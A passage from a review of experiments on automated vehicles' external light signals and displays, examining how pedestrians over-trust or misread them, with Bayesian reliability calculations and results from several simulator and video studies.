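The first failure gives better evidence about the effect of the light's timing. People who had seen the late light 18 times had only seen it come on when the car was already braking, so a lit car at full speed should have looked wrong to them. They still stepped out as often as the others. Either they had stopped comparing the light with the car's movement, or they could not compare the two in time.

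### Whether the people on the road misused the signal

Misuse depends on whether people check the signal, but Kaleefathullah and colleagues measured where people stood when the front of the car drew level with them. The 19 would therefore include someone who watched the car closely and misjudged it, but not someone who stepped out without looking and jumped back in time. Several people did step back. The researchers recommend tracking eye movements in future work, which would show who had looked at the car.

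It is harder to say what the people who stepped out should have believed. The experimenters had told them that a lit band meant a yielding car, and the light had been right all 18 times they had seen it. Laplace's rule, applied to those 18 cases, gives a 19 in 20 chance that the next light will be right. The light's actual record, including the first failure, was 18 out of 19. Both are about 95%, so a participant who expected one false light in twenty had almost perfectly calibrated trust and could still have stepped in front of the car.

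If there was a fault, it was in acting on that belief. On a real street, saving a second or two does not justify a 5% risk of being hit at 48 kilometres an hour, and anyone who accepts that risk has underrated the harm, even if they have the odds right. In a simulator the harm is close to nothing, so stepping out on a signal that is 95% reliable is reasonable. Whether the 19 people misused the signal therefore depends on how real the street felt to them. They rated the risk in the first failure at nearly 9 out of 10, but gave that rating after the car had gone past or through them.

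The task instructions were also ambiguous. They told participants to decide whether to cross based on the car's yielding behaviour, which sounds like an instruction to watch the car, but the consent form described the light as a sign of that behaviour. A participant who used the light to judge whether the car was yielding was following both the instructions and the consent form.

Afterwards, participants rated how important each cue had been to them on a five-point scale. Kaleefathullah reports averages of 4.72 for the car's speed, 4.50 for its braking, 4.14 for its distance and 4.05 for the light band. Participants rated the light lowest, yet a third of them had followed it into the road even though the car's speed showed that it was not yielding. This may be because they gave their ratings after two failures, by which time they had learned to watch the car. Even so, questionnaires that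 ask pedestrians which cues they use may understate how much they rely on a light.

### The people left out and the sound left out

The researchers excluded anyone who was on the road, or already across it, in more than six of the 18 trials in which the car did not yield. This removed seven people, who had done so in 7 to 17 trials. They considered this behaviour unrealistic because people do not walk under cars in real traffic. Excluding people who also step in front of unlit cars makes sense if the aim is to isolate the effect of the light.

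One of the exclusions is still awkward. The thesis left out six people and gives a reason for each. Three hesitated in the middle of the road, one had forgotten that the car was automated, and one crossed quickly whatever the car did. The sixth also crossed in every trial, and said he always expects a driverless car to stop for him in real life. He over-trusted the car before any light came on, and an estimate of how often pedestrians will step out should include people like him because they are also on real streets. If none of the seven had stepped out in the first failure, the rate for all 60 would have been 32%, and if all seven had, 43%. Kaleefathullah and colleagues also ran their tests on the full sample and found generally the same results.

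The figure may also be too low because the participants were young, and in the experiment by Hensch and colleagues older people trusted the signal more than younger people did. By the calculation above, an older pedestrian who also walks more slowly could not get across before a car that does not brake reaches them.

Other features of the experiment raised the figure. The simulator had no sound, so participants could not hear that the car was not slowing, and some complained about the picture quality. Some people in pilot tests had overlooked the light band, so the researchers, who wanted to study misuse, made it brighter. A real light in sunshine may attract fewer glances and cause fewer mistakes. The simulated street had one lane, one car and no other pedestrians whose hesitation might have warned the participant. The 36% is therefore a poor forecast for real streets. The comparison with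 the unlit cars is more reliable, because the missing sound and weak graphics affected both kinds of trial.

### Teaching pedestrians about the light

Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend educating pedestrians. People could learn that a light sometimes comes on by mistake, or that it may correctly show the car is yielding, but to someone else further down the road. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) examines this second problem on multi-lane streets. The hope is that such lessons would keep trust in line with what the signal can do.

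But the participants in Leeds had already learned from a consent form and a practice trial that a lit band means the car is yielding. This may have encouraged them to step into the road, because it gave them a reason to trust the light before they had any experience of it. Hensch and colleagues likewise taught their participants what the signals meant, using pictures and videos that did not mention possible faults. Education can be expected to restrain trust only if it explains when a signal is wrong.

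Research on instruction has mostly tested the first kind. Liu and Hirayama (2023), in *Pre-instruction for Pedestrians Interacting Autonomous Vehicles with eHMI*, analyse an experiment whose first results they had published in 2021. In a closed underground car park in Japan, 32 people aged 23 to 68 walked across the path of a car travelling at no more than eight kilometres an hour. Mirror film hid the driver, so the car looked driverless. Once the car had stopped, a windscreen display lit up with a Japanese word meaning that the car is not moving. When the pedestrian had crossed, the display blinked twice and went dark, and the car drove off.

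Each participant encountered a car 20 times, five times in each of four conditions, always in the same order. The first condition used an ordinary car whose driver waved them across. The second used the driverless car without a display, the third used it with the display, and the fourth used it with the display after participants had received instruction. During the instruction, they read a short explanation of when the message appears and what the blinking means, watched a demonstration from the roadside and asked questions.

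After the instruction, people found it easier to understand the car's intention and predict what it would do. They also felt less danger and more relief. Their trust in the car rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount, and they hesitated about as much as before. They walked about 5% more slowly. Their speeds varied less from person to person for most of the crossing, but more for a short stretch after the car had stopped. Liu and Hirayama link the slower pace to relief, and suggest that people felt no need to hurry for a car without a driver.

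These results show neither that instruction raises trust nor that it improves calibration. The display was right every time, so the experiment could not test whether an instructed person would notice a wrong one. Liu and Hirayama meant instruction to cover the system's limitations as well as its rules, but none of the five points in their explanation mentioned a fault, such as the car failing to detect a pedestrian. The result on relief deserves attention because relief is justified in front of a car that always waits, but becomes false safety if the car sometimes moves off early.

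The fixed order also means that some of the improvement may be practice, because the instructed trials always came last, after 15 earlier encounters with the car. *Directional Light-based External Human-Machine Interface with Onboarding* (2026) avoided this problem by instructing only half of its 30 participants, who all took part in a virtual street. That half watched a short video about a light strip on the windscreen, and the other half had to work out what the strip meant. Those who saw the video benefited at once, while the others improved gradually over repeated encounters with the car. Instruction apparently speeds up learning that would happen anyway. People learned to cross sooner and feel safer, so faster learning also brings them more quickly to the state of the Leeds participants, who had already seen 18 truthful signals.

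It is not known whether lessons about faults would work better, but the Leeds data suggest they might also make people slower to cross in front of cars that are yielding. The first failure was such a lesson, and far more vivid than a leaflet. Afterwards nobody in the early-light group stepped out for a false light, but they also set off later in front of yielding cars, losing about two-fifths of the head start that the light had given them over the unlit car. The late-light group lost about half of its head start, and five people still stepped out for a false light.

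A lesson improves calibration only if people become more careful with false lights than with true ones. If they wait longer at every lit car, they are safer, but the signal becomes less useful. To distinguish better calibration from general caution, researchers would have to teach one group only what the light means and another group how it can also fail. They would then show both groups a false light and count how many people step out, and measure how long each group waits when the light is true. No experiment described here has made that comparison.

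## Steady lights compared with lights that follow the car

The false light in Leeds misled people because the earlier lights had all been accurate. A steady signal looks the same whatever the car does, so it cannot mislead people in the same way. Most steady signals are status signals, like the cyan lamps in a 2026 US proposal. They are not necessarily safer, because they give pedestrians no warning when the car is about to drive on.

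### What a lamp should add to a pedestrian's estimate

Take again the invented car that yields 95 times in 100 by day and 70 times in 100 on a wet night, and put a lamp on it. The figures for the lamp are invented as well. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the car will stop, once a pedestrian has seen that the lamp is lit:

P(stop | lit) = P(lit | stop) × P(stop) ÷ [P(lit | stop) × P(stop) + P(lit | no stop) × P(no stop)]

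Here P(stop) is her estimate before she looks at the lamp. P(lit | stop) is the share of stops in which the lamp is lit, and P(lit | no stop) is the share of non-stops in which it is lit.

For a steady lamp both shares are 100%, so the formula leaves the estimate unchanged. On the wet night it gives 1 × 0.70 ÷ (1 × 0.70 + 1 × 0.30) = 0.70, and by day it gives 0.95. The estimate changes only if the two shares differ. If dirt hid the lamp on four cars in ten, the estimate would still be the same, as long as dirt was equally common on the cars that stop and the cars that don't.

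If the lamp is instead lit in 98% of cases where the car stops and 2% of cases where it doesn't, seeing it lit multiplies the odds of a stop by 49. The chance of a stop rises from 95% to 99.9% by day and from 70% to 99.1% on the wet night. If the lamp is dark on the wet night, the chance falls to 4.5%, which gives someone who would have crossed at 70% a reason to wait. A steady lamp can't give this warning because it is always lit.

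A steady status signal shows pedestrians that a car is driverless, which helps them predict whether it will stop. Suppose that half the cars on a street are driverless and that, by day, they yield 95% of the time while human drivers yield 60% of the time. A pedestrian who cannot tell them apart should expect a car to stop 77.5% of the time, and a lit lamp justifies raising that to 95%. That figure is an average over all driverless cars in daylight. On a wet night the right figure is 70%, but the lamp looks the same, so she has to make the correction herself. Some researchers have tried displaying the car's confidence level to make this correction for her.

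### Faults that also light the lamp

The 2% figure assumes that the lamp's errors have little to do with the car's. Whether that is true depends on why the car doesn't stop. If the car never detects the pedestrian, it plans no stop, and an intent signal correctly stays off. If it detects her, plans to stop, lights the lamp and then slides on the wet road, the lamp is lit but the car doesn't stop. The same happens if the software loses track of her after lighting the lamp.

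If faults like these light the lamp in 30% of the wet-night approaches where the car does not stop, the lamp is only 3.3 times as likely to be lit when the car is going to stop as when it is not. The chance that a car with its lamp lit will stop then falls from 99.1% to 88.4%. The table counts 1,000 wet-night approaches, of which 700 end in a stop.

| Lamp | Lit, car stops | Lit, car drives on | Chance of a stop if lit | Chance of a stop if dark |
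|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 700 | 300 | 70% | never dark |
| Follows the car | 686 | 6 | 99.1% | 4.5% |
| Follows the car, but some faults light it | 686 | 90 | 88.4% | 6.3% |

Even the faulty changing lamp is better evidence than the steady one of whether the car will stop. A pedestrian who has learned by day that a lit lamp means a stop 99.9% of the time will overestimate the chance of a stop by 11.5 percentage points when she sees it lit on the wet night. With the steady lamp, her error is 25 points, the same as with no lamp.

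A lamp that changes with the car's movement is not necessarily safer than a steady one. A pedestrian who is sure that the car will stop steps into the road, while one who is only fairly sure may look at the car again. Which lamp leads more people to step in front of moving cars depends on how pedestrians act when they see each one.

### A steady band that changed nothing

*Impact of External Human–Machine Interface Communication Strategies of Automated Vehicles* (2021) reports an experiment similar to the situation in the calculation. Sixty-two people in virtual-reality headsets stood at a kerb while a car approached from the left at 30 kilometres an hour. They pressed a button when they wanted to cross, then walked. Some cars were ordinary ones with no signal. Others were driverless, with a band of LEDs round the body that glowed a steady cyan. A third kind had the same glowing band with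 an added animation, which signalled that the car had perceived the pedestrian, that it was going to brake, or both, depending on the participant's group.

Each participant met four cars with only the steady band and four ordinary cars. Two of each kind stopped and two drove on, so a participant who kept count would have put the chance of a stop at one half with or without the band. Cars with the animation always stopped, as the experimenters had told participants they would.

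| Average | Ordinary car | Steady band | Band with animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the decision to cross (seconds) | 10.89 | 10.85 | 10.26 |
| Certainty about the decision (1 to 5) | 4.07 | 4.05 | 4.62 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 9) | 7.08 | 7.11 | 7.82 |

The steady band made no significant difference to any of these. Participants ignored it, which is the correct response under Bayes' rule. They decided about 0.6 seconds sooner when they saw the animation, but it came on 5.3 metres before the car began to brake, a distance the car covers in 0.64 seconds at 30 kilometres an hour. The animation may have helped only because it appeared before the braking started.

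Participants looked right, where other traffic could appear, in 28% to 30% of trials at the kerb and in 2% to 5% while crossing, with no significant difference between the kinds of car. By contrast, in an earlier experiment by Kitazaki and Daimon (2018), people checked for oncoming traffic less often when the signal changed than when it was steady.

In the last trial, an ordinary car turned into the street from the right just after the participant had pressed the button in front of a yielding car with the animation. Only two people looked right as they crossed, and the rest had a near miss. The near misses do not show that the animation made anyone careless, because people had hardly ever looked right while crossing in the other trials either, and the researchers never tested the same event with a steady band.

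The experiment provides only limited reassurance about steady lights. Participants were told in a briefing that only braking or the animation guaranteed a stop, so they could infer that the steady band did not. Pedestrians on a street get no such briefing. The cars without a band also had human drivers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the light from the effect of the car being driverless. If people were a little warier of driverless cars and the steady band reassured them a little, the two effects could have cancelled out.

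### Three signals on the same vehicle

Lau, Jipp and Oehl (2022), in *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians*, avoided that mixture by changing only the signal on a driverless vehicle. They analysed the answers of 149 people aged 19 to 71, who watched twelve short videos online. The videos showed the viewpoint of a pedestrian in a shared space, a street area without signs showing who has priority. The vehicle was either a small car modelled on the BMW i3 or a bus. Each appeared with each of three signals, once yielding and once not, in random order.

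A band of LEDs ran around the outside of the vehicle, below the windscreen. The condition without a signal had no band. The paper's static signal was a band lit continuously from the start of the video to show that the vehicle was driving itself. The dynamic signal looked the same until the vehicle was 25 metres from the pedestrian, when it began to pulse about once every 1.5 seconds to show that the vehicle would yield. Tutorial videos and written instructions explained the signals beforehand.

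A yielding vehicle began to brake at the same 25-metre mark. It slowed from 30 to 20 kilometres an hour, then braked harder, and was down to 2 when the video ended at 11 metres. A vehicle that did not yield kept to 30 kilometres an hour until its video ended, also at 11 metres. On that vehicle the pulsing band was false, but the steady band was still accurate because the vehicle was driving itself.

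After each video, participants rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to cross in front of the vehicle, how much they would trust it to stop for them, and how "safety-enhancing" they had found its behaviour. The paper calls the last rating perceived safety.

| Average rating | No signal | Steady band | Pulsing band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to cross, car yields | 3.96 | 4.17 | 5.75 |
| Willingness to cross, bus yields | 3.78 | 4.17 | 5.67 |
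| Willingness to cross, car does not yield | 1.89 | 2.22 | 3.55 |
| Willingness to cross, bus does not yield | 1.66 | 1.89 | 3.54 |
| Perceived safety, car does not yield | 2.37 | 3.17 | 3.58 |
| Perceived safety, bus does not yield | 2.37 | 2.97 | 3.73 |

The pulsing band raised willingness to cross by 1.7 to 1.9 points whether or not the vehicle was yielding, nearly as much as braking did when there was no signal (about 2.1 points). People were almost as willing to cross in front of a car that kept its speed while showing a false pulse (3.55) as in front of a car that was braking with no signal (3.96).

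The false pulse also raised perceived safety more than the steady band did. The difference between the two bands is clear for the bus (p < 0.001) but weaker for the small car than Lau and colleagues suggest. The small car's p-value of 0.023 is above the 0.003 threshold they set for these comparisons, and they describe the ratings with the pulsing band as lower although the averages are higher. On willingness to cross, though, the false pulse did far more harm than the steady band with both vehicles.

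### What the steady band did to the ratings

Lau and colleagues concentrate on the false pulse, but they also tested a steady band. Trust that the vehicle would stop, averaged over yielding and non-yielding vehicles, was 2.74 without a signal, 2.97 with the steady band and 4.38 with the pulsing one. The steady band's effect is small but statistically significant. It should not have affected trust at all, because vehicles with the band yielded exactly as often as vehicles without it.

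Perceived safety changed more. When the vehicle did not yield, the steady band added 0.80 points for the car and 0.60 for the bus. These increases were two-thirds of the false pulse's effect for the car and just under half for the bus. The averages for yielding vehicles can be calculated from the published overall means. Without a signal, perceived safety was about 3.7 when the vehicle yielded and 2.4 when it did not, a gap of 1.3 points. With the steady band, it was 3.9 and 3.1, a gap of 0.9.

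So the steady band raised ratings more for the vehicle that drove on than for the one that braked, which narrowed the gap between the two ratings. In Lee and See's terms, it lowered the resolution of people's sense of safety. Of the results on steady lights, this comes closest to false safety. However, the paper reports no test of this narrowing, and the question asked about the vehicle's behaviour, so participants might have rated a lit vehicle higher simply because it was easier to see.

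The narrowing did not extend to willingness to cross, which was about 2.1 points higher for a yielding vehicle than for a non-yielding one, with or without the steady band. Participants also rated how much the band had helped them judge whether to cross. With the false pulse, these ratings correlated with willingness to cross (0.81 for the car and 0.73 for the bus), so people who found the light more helpful tended to be more willing to walk in front of a vehicle that was not slowing. There was no such correlation with the steady band.

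Participants found the steady band more helpful when the car drove on (3.46) than when it yielded (2.75). Perhaps the tutorial had taught them to expect a pulse from a yielding car, so they took a steady band as a sign that the car would not yield. If so, the steady light would not have this cautionary meaning on a street where no driverless car has a pulsing one, and it might raise trust there by more than 0.23 points.

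Other features of the design make it less clear how far the false pulse fooled people. The videos ended with the vehicle 11 metres away, about 1.3 seconds from the pedestrian if it kept its speed. It could still have stopped by braking at about 3.2 metres per second squared, more gently than in the last phase of braking in the yielding videos. Participants never saw it fail to stop, so one who trusted the pulse may have been expecting it to brake late.

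A small video also makes speed hard to judge, and Lau and colleagues accept that this may have drawn attention to the light. They cite a 2020 experiment by Dey and colleagues with a realistic vehicle, in which people went mainly by the car's movement when the light contradicted it. However, Lau and colleagues left out 29 people who had not noticed any change in the vehicle's movement or were not sure they had. This may have made the light seem less influential, because those people would probably rely on it most.

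### When the car fails and the intent light stays dark

Faas, Kraus and colleagues (2021) tested what people come to expect of a light after seeing it many times, which a single clip cannot show. In *Calibrating Pedestrians' Trust in Automated Vehicles*, 67 people watched videos of repeated encounters with a driverless car. Some saw only a status signal, and others also saw a signal of the car's intent to yield. In each group, the car failed to yield for some participants and not for others.

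Trust rose over the first encounters, and people started crossing sooner. After a failure, trust fell and then recovered quickly, as in the other experiments with a single fault. It fell further with the status signal alone than with the intent signal added, and the odds of colliding with the car were about seven times as high. Seven times the odds is less than seven times the probability. For example, if 10 in 100 people collided with the car when it had both signals, 44 in 100 would do so when it had only the status signal.

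The size of the effect is uncertain because the groups were small. The study divided 67 people among four combinations of signal and failure, with about 17 in each. If each person faced one failure, eight collisions in one group of 17 and two in another would give an odds ratio of 6.7. Seven and three collisions would give 3.3, so a different outcome for one person in each group would roughly halve the ratio.

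This result seems to contradict that of Lau and colleagues, who found the changing light more dangerous. The likely reason is that the car failed differently in the two studies. Lau and colleagues made the light pulse on a vehicle that did not yield. In the repeated encounters, the intent signal stayed dark, which presumably helped by giving people who had got used to waiting for it a reason to wait. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* supports this explanation, since there too a signal that failed to come on drew people's attention to a car that was not yielding. People who had only a status signal saw nothing unusual until the car failed to slow.

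Which lamp is safer therefore depends on the kind of fault, as set out in the table above. In the Leeds figures, 36% of people were on the road under the false light, compared with about 0.6% when an unlit car drove past (four people in 636 trials, if each did it once). At these rates, a lamp that is falsely lit 2% of the times a car doesn't stop would put roughly 1.3 people in every 100 in front of a car that drives on, and a lamp falsely lit 30% of those times would put roughly 11 there.

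A steady lamp would be safer only if it led fewer people than that to step out, and the Leeds experiment did not test one. The rates would also change as people learned, since nobody in the early-light group stepped out for the second false light. But the calculation shows why any claim about whether changing lights are safer needs a figure for how often the light is on when the car fails.

An engineer can influence that figure by choosing what switches the light on. A light triggered by the car's plan to stop can come on before a stop that the car never makes. A light triggered by the brakes stays off if the car does not brake, which would have prevented the Leeds error, but it would still be lit on a car sliding in the rain with its brakes on. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* compared a light meaning "I am braking" with one meaning "I intend to yield to you".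 People understood both on a yielding car, but the braking light was easier to misread, because they repeatedly took it to mean that the car was yielding when it had slowed for some other reason.

### How much of the case against steady lights is inference

*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* reports that some participants in a 2020 study by Faas and colleagues, which compared kinds of information a car might display, worried afterwards that showing the driving mode could lead people to trust the car too much and so pay it less attention. This is a prediction about behaviour, and the cue ratings in Leeds suggest that what people say about their own crossing is a poor guide to what they do.

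The measurements support a narrower claim than the prediction. A steady light band slightly raised people's trust that a vehicle would stop, even when the light was unrelated to whether it would, and made vehicles that were not stopping seem safer. In virtual reality, it did not change when people made decisions or how certain they were about them. After repeated encounters, people were more exposed to a failure with a status signal alone than with one that also showed the vehicle's intent. Faas, Kraus and colleagues conclude that a status signal can lead to over-trust, but all their participants saw one. Someone who meets an unlit driverless car that always stops may come to trust it just as much, and would be just as exposed if it failed.

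Newer work does not fill this gap because it mostly studies lights that change. The 2025 comparison of braking and yielding lights had no steady signal. In *eHMI for All*, the 2026 experiment with pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, the car had a light around its rear-view mirror that marked it as driverless, but the researchers did not test that light by itself. They tested the car with and without a cyan band that pulsed when it was going to yield. They chose only situations where the car yielded to the participant, because a slowing car is the hardest to interpret and a signal can help most there. That choice was reasonable, but it means that trusting the car more was never a mistake in their experiment. Their finding that the band raised trust therefore cannot be compared with the results for the false pulse in the videos by Lau and colleagues, and it provides no evidence about steady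 lights.

The idea that pedestrians would trust a steady lamp as much on a wet night as they had in the afternoon is also still an inference. It is based on Bayes' rule, which can be used to work out what people should conclude from a lamp, and on the small rises in trust and perceived safety, which suggest that they conclude a little more than they should. In the experiments with steady lights, the car's chance of stopping did not vary with conditions such as the weather, so participants had no chance to notice that they should trust the same light less at some times than at others.

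Trust fell more among people who had only the status signal, which suggests another disadvantage of steady lights. In Leeds, people could blame the light and go on trusting unlit cars. When a car with a steady light fails, a pedestrian can't separate it from the others in this way, because they all look the same. She can either trust every driverless car less, including the ones that will stop, or trust them all as much as before.

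## Correct signals that pedestrians read too broadly

A light that comes on only when a car is braking can still lead a pedestrian into danger if they take it to mean that it is safe to cross. The car may be braking for another pedestrian or for a queue at a red light, or it may be stopping for them while a car in the next lane drives on.

The chance of a safe crossing is a product of several chances, and a light on one car bears on only one of them:

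P(safe | lit) = P(car slows | lit) × P(it slows for her | it slows) × P(no other car drives on)

In an invented example, a lit lamp means the car will slow 99.9% of the time, one slowing car in five is slowing for something other than the pedestrian, and a car in the next lane fails to stop at one crossing in twenty. If she is safe only when the car slows, it is slowing for her, and the car in the next lane stops, her chance of being safe is 0.999 × 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%. A perfect lamp would raise that by less than a tenth of a percentage point. She needs to know whether the car is slowing for her and whether traffic in the next lane will stop.

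### A car that slows for a queue

Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, placed 30 people aged 20 to 36 beside a single-lane road in virtual reality. Two cars were waiting at a red light 34 metres to the left, and two more approached from the right at 48 kilometres an hour, three seconds apart. The leading car always drove past and joined the queue. At that moment the following car, 40 metres away, began to brake. In 24 of every 30 trials it stopped three metres short of the pedestrian, and in the other six it rolled past to join the queue. Participants decided whether to cross between the two approaching cars.

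Each participant completed 30 trials without a signal, 30 with a cyan light band that pulsed slowly around the windscreen, and 30 with headlights that flashed three times. Both signals started whenever the car began to brake, whatever the reason, and nobody told participants what they meant. The car was always braking when a signal started, but one time in five it was not giving way.

At first, pedestrians could tell little from the car's movement about whether it was yielding or queuing. One second after braking began, the yielding car was less than half a metre behind where the queuing car would have been. After two seconds, the yielding car was travelling at 31 kilometres an hour and the queuing car at 37. The queuing car reached the pedestrian after 3.8 seconds, still travelling at about 27 kilometres an hour.

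At the walking pace and car width used in the calculation for the 2020 Leeds experiment, a pedestrian who set off at once would have crossed safely in front of either car. But the queuing car would have hit anyone who set off between about 1.6 and 3.0 seconds after it began to brake, when it was roughly 20 to 7 metres away.

| Share of trials | No signal | Pulsing band | Flashing headlights |
|---|---|---|---|
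| Crossed, car yielding | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Crossed while the yielding car was 6 to 39 metres away | 21% | 21% | 34% |
| Crossed, car joining the queue | 57% | 54% | 57% |
| Crossed while the queuing car was 6 to 39 metres away | 11% | 7% | 17% |

The headlights changed when people crossed in front of the queuing car but did not make more people cross. More crossings happened at the middle distances, which include the dangerous ones, and fewer happened as soon as the gap opened. With the headlights, people set off an average of 0.18 seconds after the gap opened, compared with 0.07 seconds with the band or no signal.

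The queuing car hit participants 14 times, 11 of them while flashing its headlights. That is 6% of the 174 queuing trials with headlights, against less than 1% of the 348 others. The difference is statistically significant, but the same five people had all 14 collisions. Lee and colleagues excluded a sixth person, whom the car hit in 17 of 18 queuing trials. The change in crossing times is better evidence that the headlights misled people, because it doesn't depend on a few participants.

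The pulsing band had no measurable effect on crossings, although people in an earlier rating task had judged it almost as good a sign of "I am giving way" as flashing headlights (3.93 against 4.18 out of 5). British drivers commonly flash their headlights to give way, though the UK's Highway Code does not accept this use, and the participants had all lived in the UK for at least ten months. A new light seems to be safe from this misreading only while people do not know what it means. In the 2020 Leeds experiment, where a consent form had explained a similar band, a third of the participants stepped into the road in response to it.

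People did learn. Thirteen of the 14 collisions happened in the first two of the three blocks, and nine of the 11 with headlights happened in the first two queuing trials of a block. Over the trials, people set off later in front of yielding cars that signalled, apparently waiting until the braking was obvious. In front of queuing cars, they increasingly crossed at once or not at all. But some learned only after a collision, and by setting off later people lost part of the time that the signal was supposed to save.

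The obvious remedy is for the car to flash only when it is yielding to a pedestrian. In this experiment, braking cars yielded 80% of the time whether or not they flashed, so the flash gave pedestrians no extra information. If the queuing cars had not flashed, every flash would have meant that the car was yielding, and pedestrians would have had reason to wait when a car braked without flashing.

This remedy requires the car's software to identify why the car is slowing, and the reasons can overlap. A car that is joining a queue may also have room to let someone cross. Keeping the signal off would make that pedestrian wait unnecessarily, but if it lights up, they may still be in the road when the queue moves. Pedestrians would also have to learn that a driverless car with its signal off is not yielding to them, although most cars on the street would be ordinary ones that yield without any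 signal. The remedy also fails when the car yields to one person while another is watching.

### Two people at the same kerb

A signal's communication resolution is how well it shows whom it is meant for. *Designing Wearable Augmented Reality Concepts to Support Scalability in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) describes the risk that, when everyone nearby can see a display, pedestrians will act on a message meant for someone else. In a 2021 experiment with two pedestrians, yielding messages that were not aimed at a specific person made participants more willing to cross even when the car was stopping for the other pedestrian. *Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2023), a review of 54 papers, lists unclear recipients among the most pressing problems with external signals.

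*Evaluating Autonomous Vehicle External Communication Using a Multi-Pedestrian VR Simulator* (Tran, Parker and colleagues, 2024) reports that only nine of 70 designs in a 2020 survey made clear who the signal was for. It also describes an experiment by Dietrich and colleagues in which a car signalled to a virtual pedestrian on the far side of the road. Participants tended to think an undirected light was meant for them, and Dietrich and colleagues advised designers to direct the signal or leave it out. People made the opposite error in a video study by Wilbrink and colleagues, where they were less willing to cross when other pedestrians stood on either side of them.

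In their own experiment, Tran and colleagues tested 25 people in pairs of strangers, who stood ten metres apart on the same virtual pavement and saw each other as avatars. A car approached at 50 kilometres an hour and braked for one of them, for the other or for neither. The researchers compared an unlit car with three ways of signalling to a pedestrian. In the first, a light band on the car swept inwards when it was yielding, and the car projected a green crossing onto the road once it had stopped. In the second, kerbstones lit up red or green where each person stood. In the third, smart glasses showed each wearer a warning or a message that it was safe to cross.

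When the car stopped, people set off 3.5 seconds sooner with the kerb lights than with no signal, and 2.5 seconds sooner with the glasses. With signals on the car, they set off about 1.3 seconds sooner, which was not a significant difference. Signals at the pedestrian's own position therefore removed more doubt than signals on the car.

The experiment offers less evidence about over-trust. Its only collision happened with no signal, to someone who wanted to test whether the car would stop. People sometimes read the projected crossing so narrowly that they didn't cross. One participant twice refused to cross when the car had stopped for the other pedestrian, because the projection "felt very targeted at that specific person".

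Each way of addressing a signal to pedestrians has drawbacks. Kerb lights need installation and maintenance on every street that uses them. Glasses help only people who own and charge them, and they raise privacy concerns. Signals on the car cost the least to deploy, but the researchers had to delay them to prevent misreading. The car began to brake 40 metres away and the band began its sweep at 20 metres, so that people would have to watch the car first. The car was still travelling at about 35 kilometres an hour when the sweep began, but the delay had removed much of the advance notice that an early light can give.

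The kerb lights and the glasses also gave advice, which ISO wants external signals to avoid. A green kerbstone under a pedestrian's feet is clearly meant for that pedestrian, so a wrong signal there would probably be harder to ignore than a wrong light on a passing car. Tran and colleagues did not test a wrong kerb light.

Other designs try to address people from the car itself. *CommDisk* (2021) proposes a single signal, visible from all around the car, that would make clear which person it is meant for. *Towards Adaptive External Communication in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a system by Pennycooke that detects several pedestrians and speaks to them in turn through directional sound. This requires a quiet enough street and a shared language, and it takes time when several people are waiting. A pulsing band avoids the language problem, which is one reason *eHMI for All* chose it,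 but everyone sees it at once.

In the paired experiment, strangers also often looked to each other for a cue when the car gave no clear signal. One pedestrian who misreads a light could therefore lead someone who never looked at it to cross as well.

### The car in the next lane

Even a signal that reaches the right person usually applies to only one lane. In every trial of the 2026 experiment in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, the cars in one lane yielded and those in the other did not. Forty-five people aged 20 to 28, wearing eye-tracking headsets, crossed two lanes of driverless cars on a virtual four-lane street. The cars came from the left at 14.4 kilometres an hour, four seconds apart.

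The cars in each lane displayed nothing, a description of what the car was doing ("Braking" or "Driving"), or an instruction to the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop"). Each person saw the nine combinations of these displays twice, once with each lane yielding, for 18 trials.

People waited 11.7 seconds on average without displays, 8.9 seconds when only the near lane had descriptions and 7.6 seconds when it had instructions. Displays in both lanes made them wait longer than no displays, between 13.4 and 15.0 seconds, because they had to read two messages and work out which one applied.

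The displays also drew people's eyes. With no displays, participants spent 17% of the time they looked at cars before crossing on the far-lane cars. When only the far-lane cars had displays, this rose to 27% with instructions and 34% with descriptions. The researchers call this distraction, but a person about to cross the far lane has good reason to look at it. The results partly support both views, since people who looked more at the far-lane cars had more serious conflicts in the near lane, while people who looked more at the far-lane displays had fewer in the far lane.

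A serious conflict here means a car reached the crossing point less than 1.5 seconds after the pedestrian left it. In the near lane, that gap fell from an average of 2.6 seconds with no displays to 1.7 to 2.0 seconds with displays in one lane and 1.2 to 1.9 seconds with displays in both.

The researchers counted a person as misled by a yielding car's display if the time they spent looking at cars in the lane that did not yield and the time they spent waiting for those cars both fell below a threshold. They set the thresholds from trials in which the yielding cars had no display. The table shows what share of the 45 people met this definition in each trial.

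| Display on yielding cars | Display on cars that drove on | Near lane yielded, far lane drove on | Far lane yielded, near lane drove on |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Walk" | None | 42% | 53% |
| "Walk" | "Stop" | 4% | 47% |
| "Walk" | "Driving" | 4% | 9% |
| "Braking" | None | 16% | 11% |
| "Braking" | "Stop" | 31% | 11% |
| "Braking" | "Driving" | 29% | 7% |

When the other lane had no displays, "Walk" misled far more people than "Braking". This supports ISO's rule against advice, because "Walk" seems to cover the whole road, while "Braking" describes one car. But participants rated instructions like "Walk" as more useful and satisfying, and decided faster with them.

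The comparison reversed when cars in the near lane yielded and the far-lane cars also had displays. "Walk" then misled two people in 45, and "Braking" misled 13 or 14. The researchers suggest that instructions are easier to understand, so a second display corrects them more easily. That would explain the 4% misled with "Stop", but not why "Driving" worked equally well.

The definition of being misled may include some people who crossed quickly and safely, because a signal that helps people decide quickly shortens both their looks and their waits. Still, taken at face value, the regression coefficients imply that people misled by the far lane had about five times the odds of a serious conflict in the near lane, and people misled by the near lane had a little over twice the odds of one in the far lane.

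In the right-hand column, more than half of the people were misled when the far-lane cars showed "Walk" and the near-lane cars drove on without a display. Showing "Stop" on the near-lane cars barely helped, while "Driving" cut the share to 9%. A queuing car that keeps its display off, as the experiment by Lee and colleagues would support, is therefore safest on a road where no other car is showing an invitation to cross.

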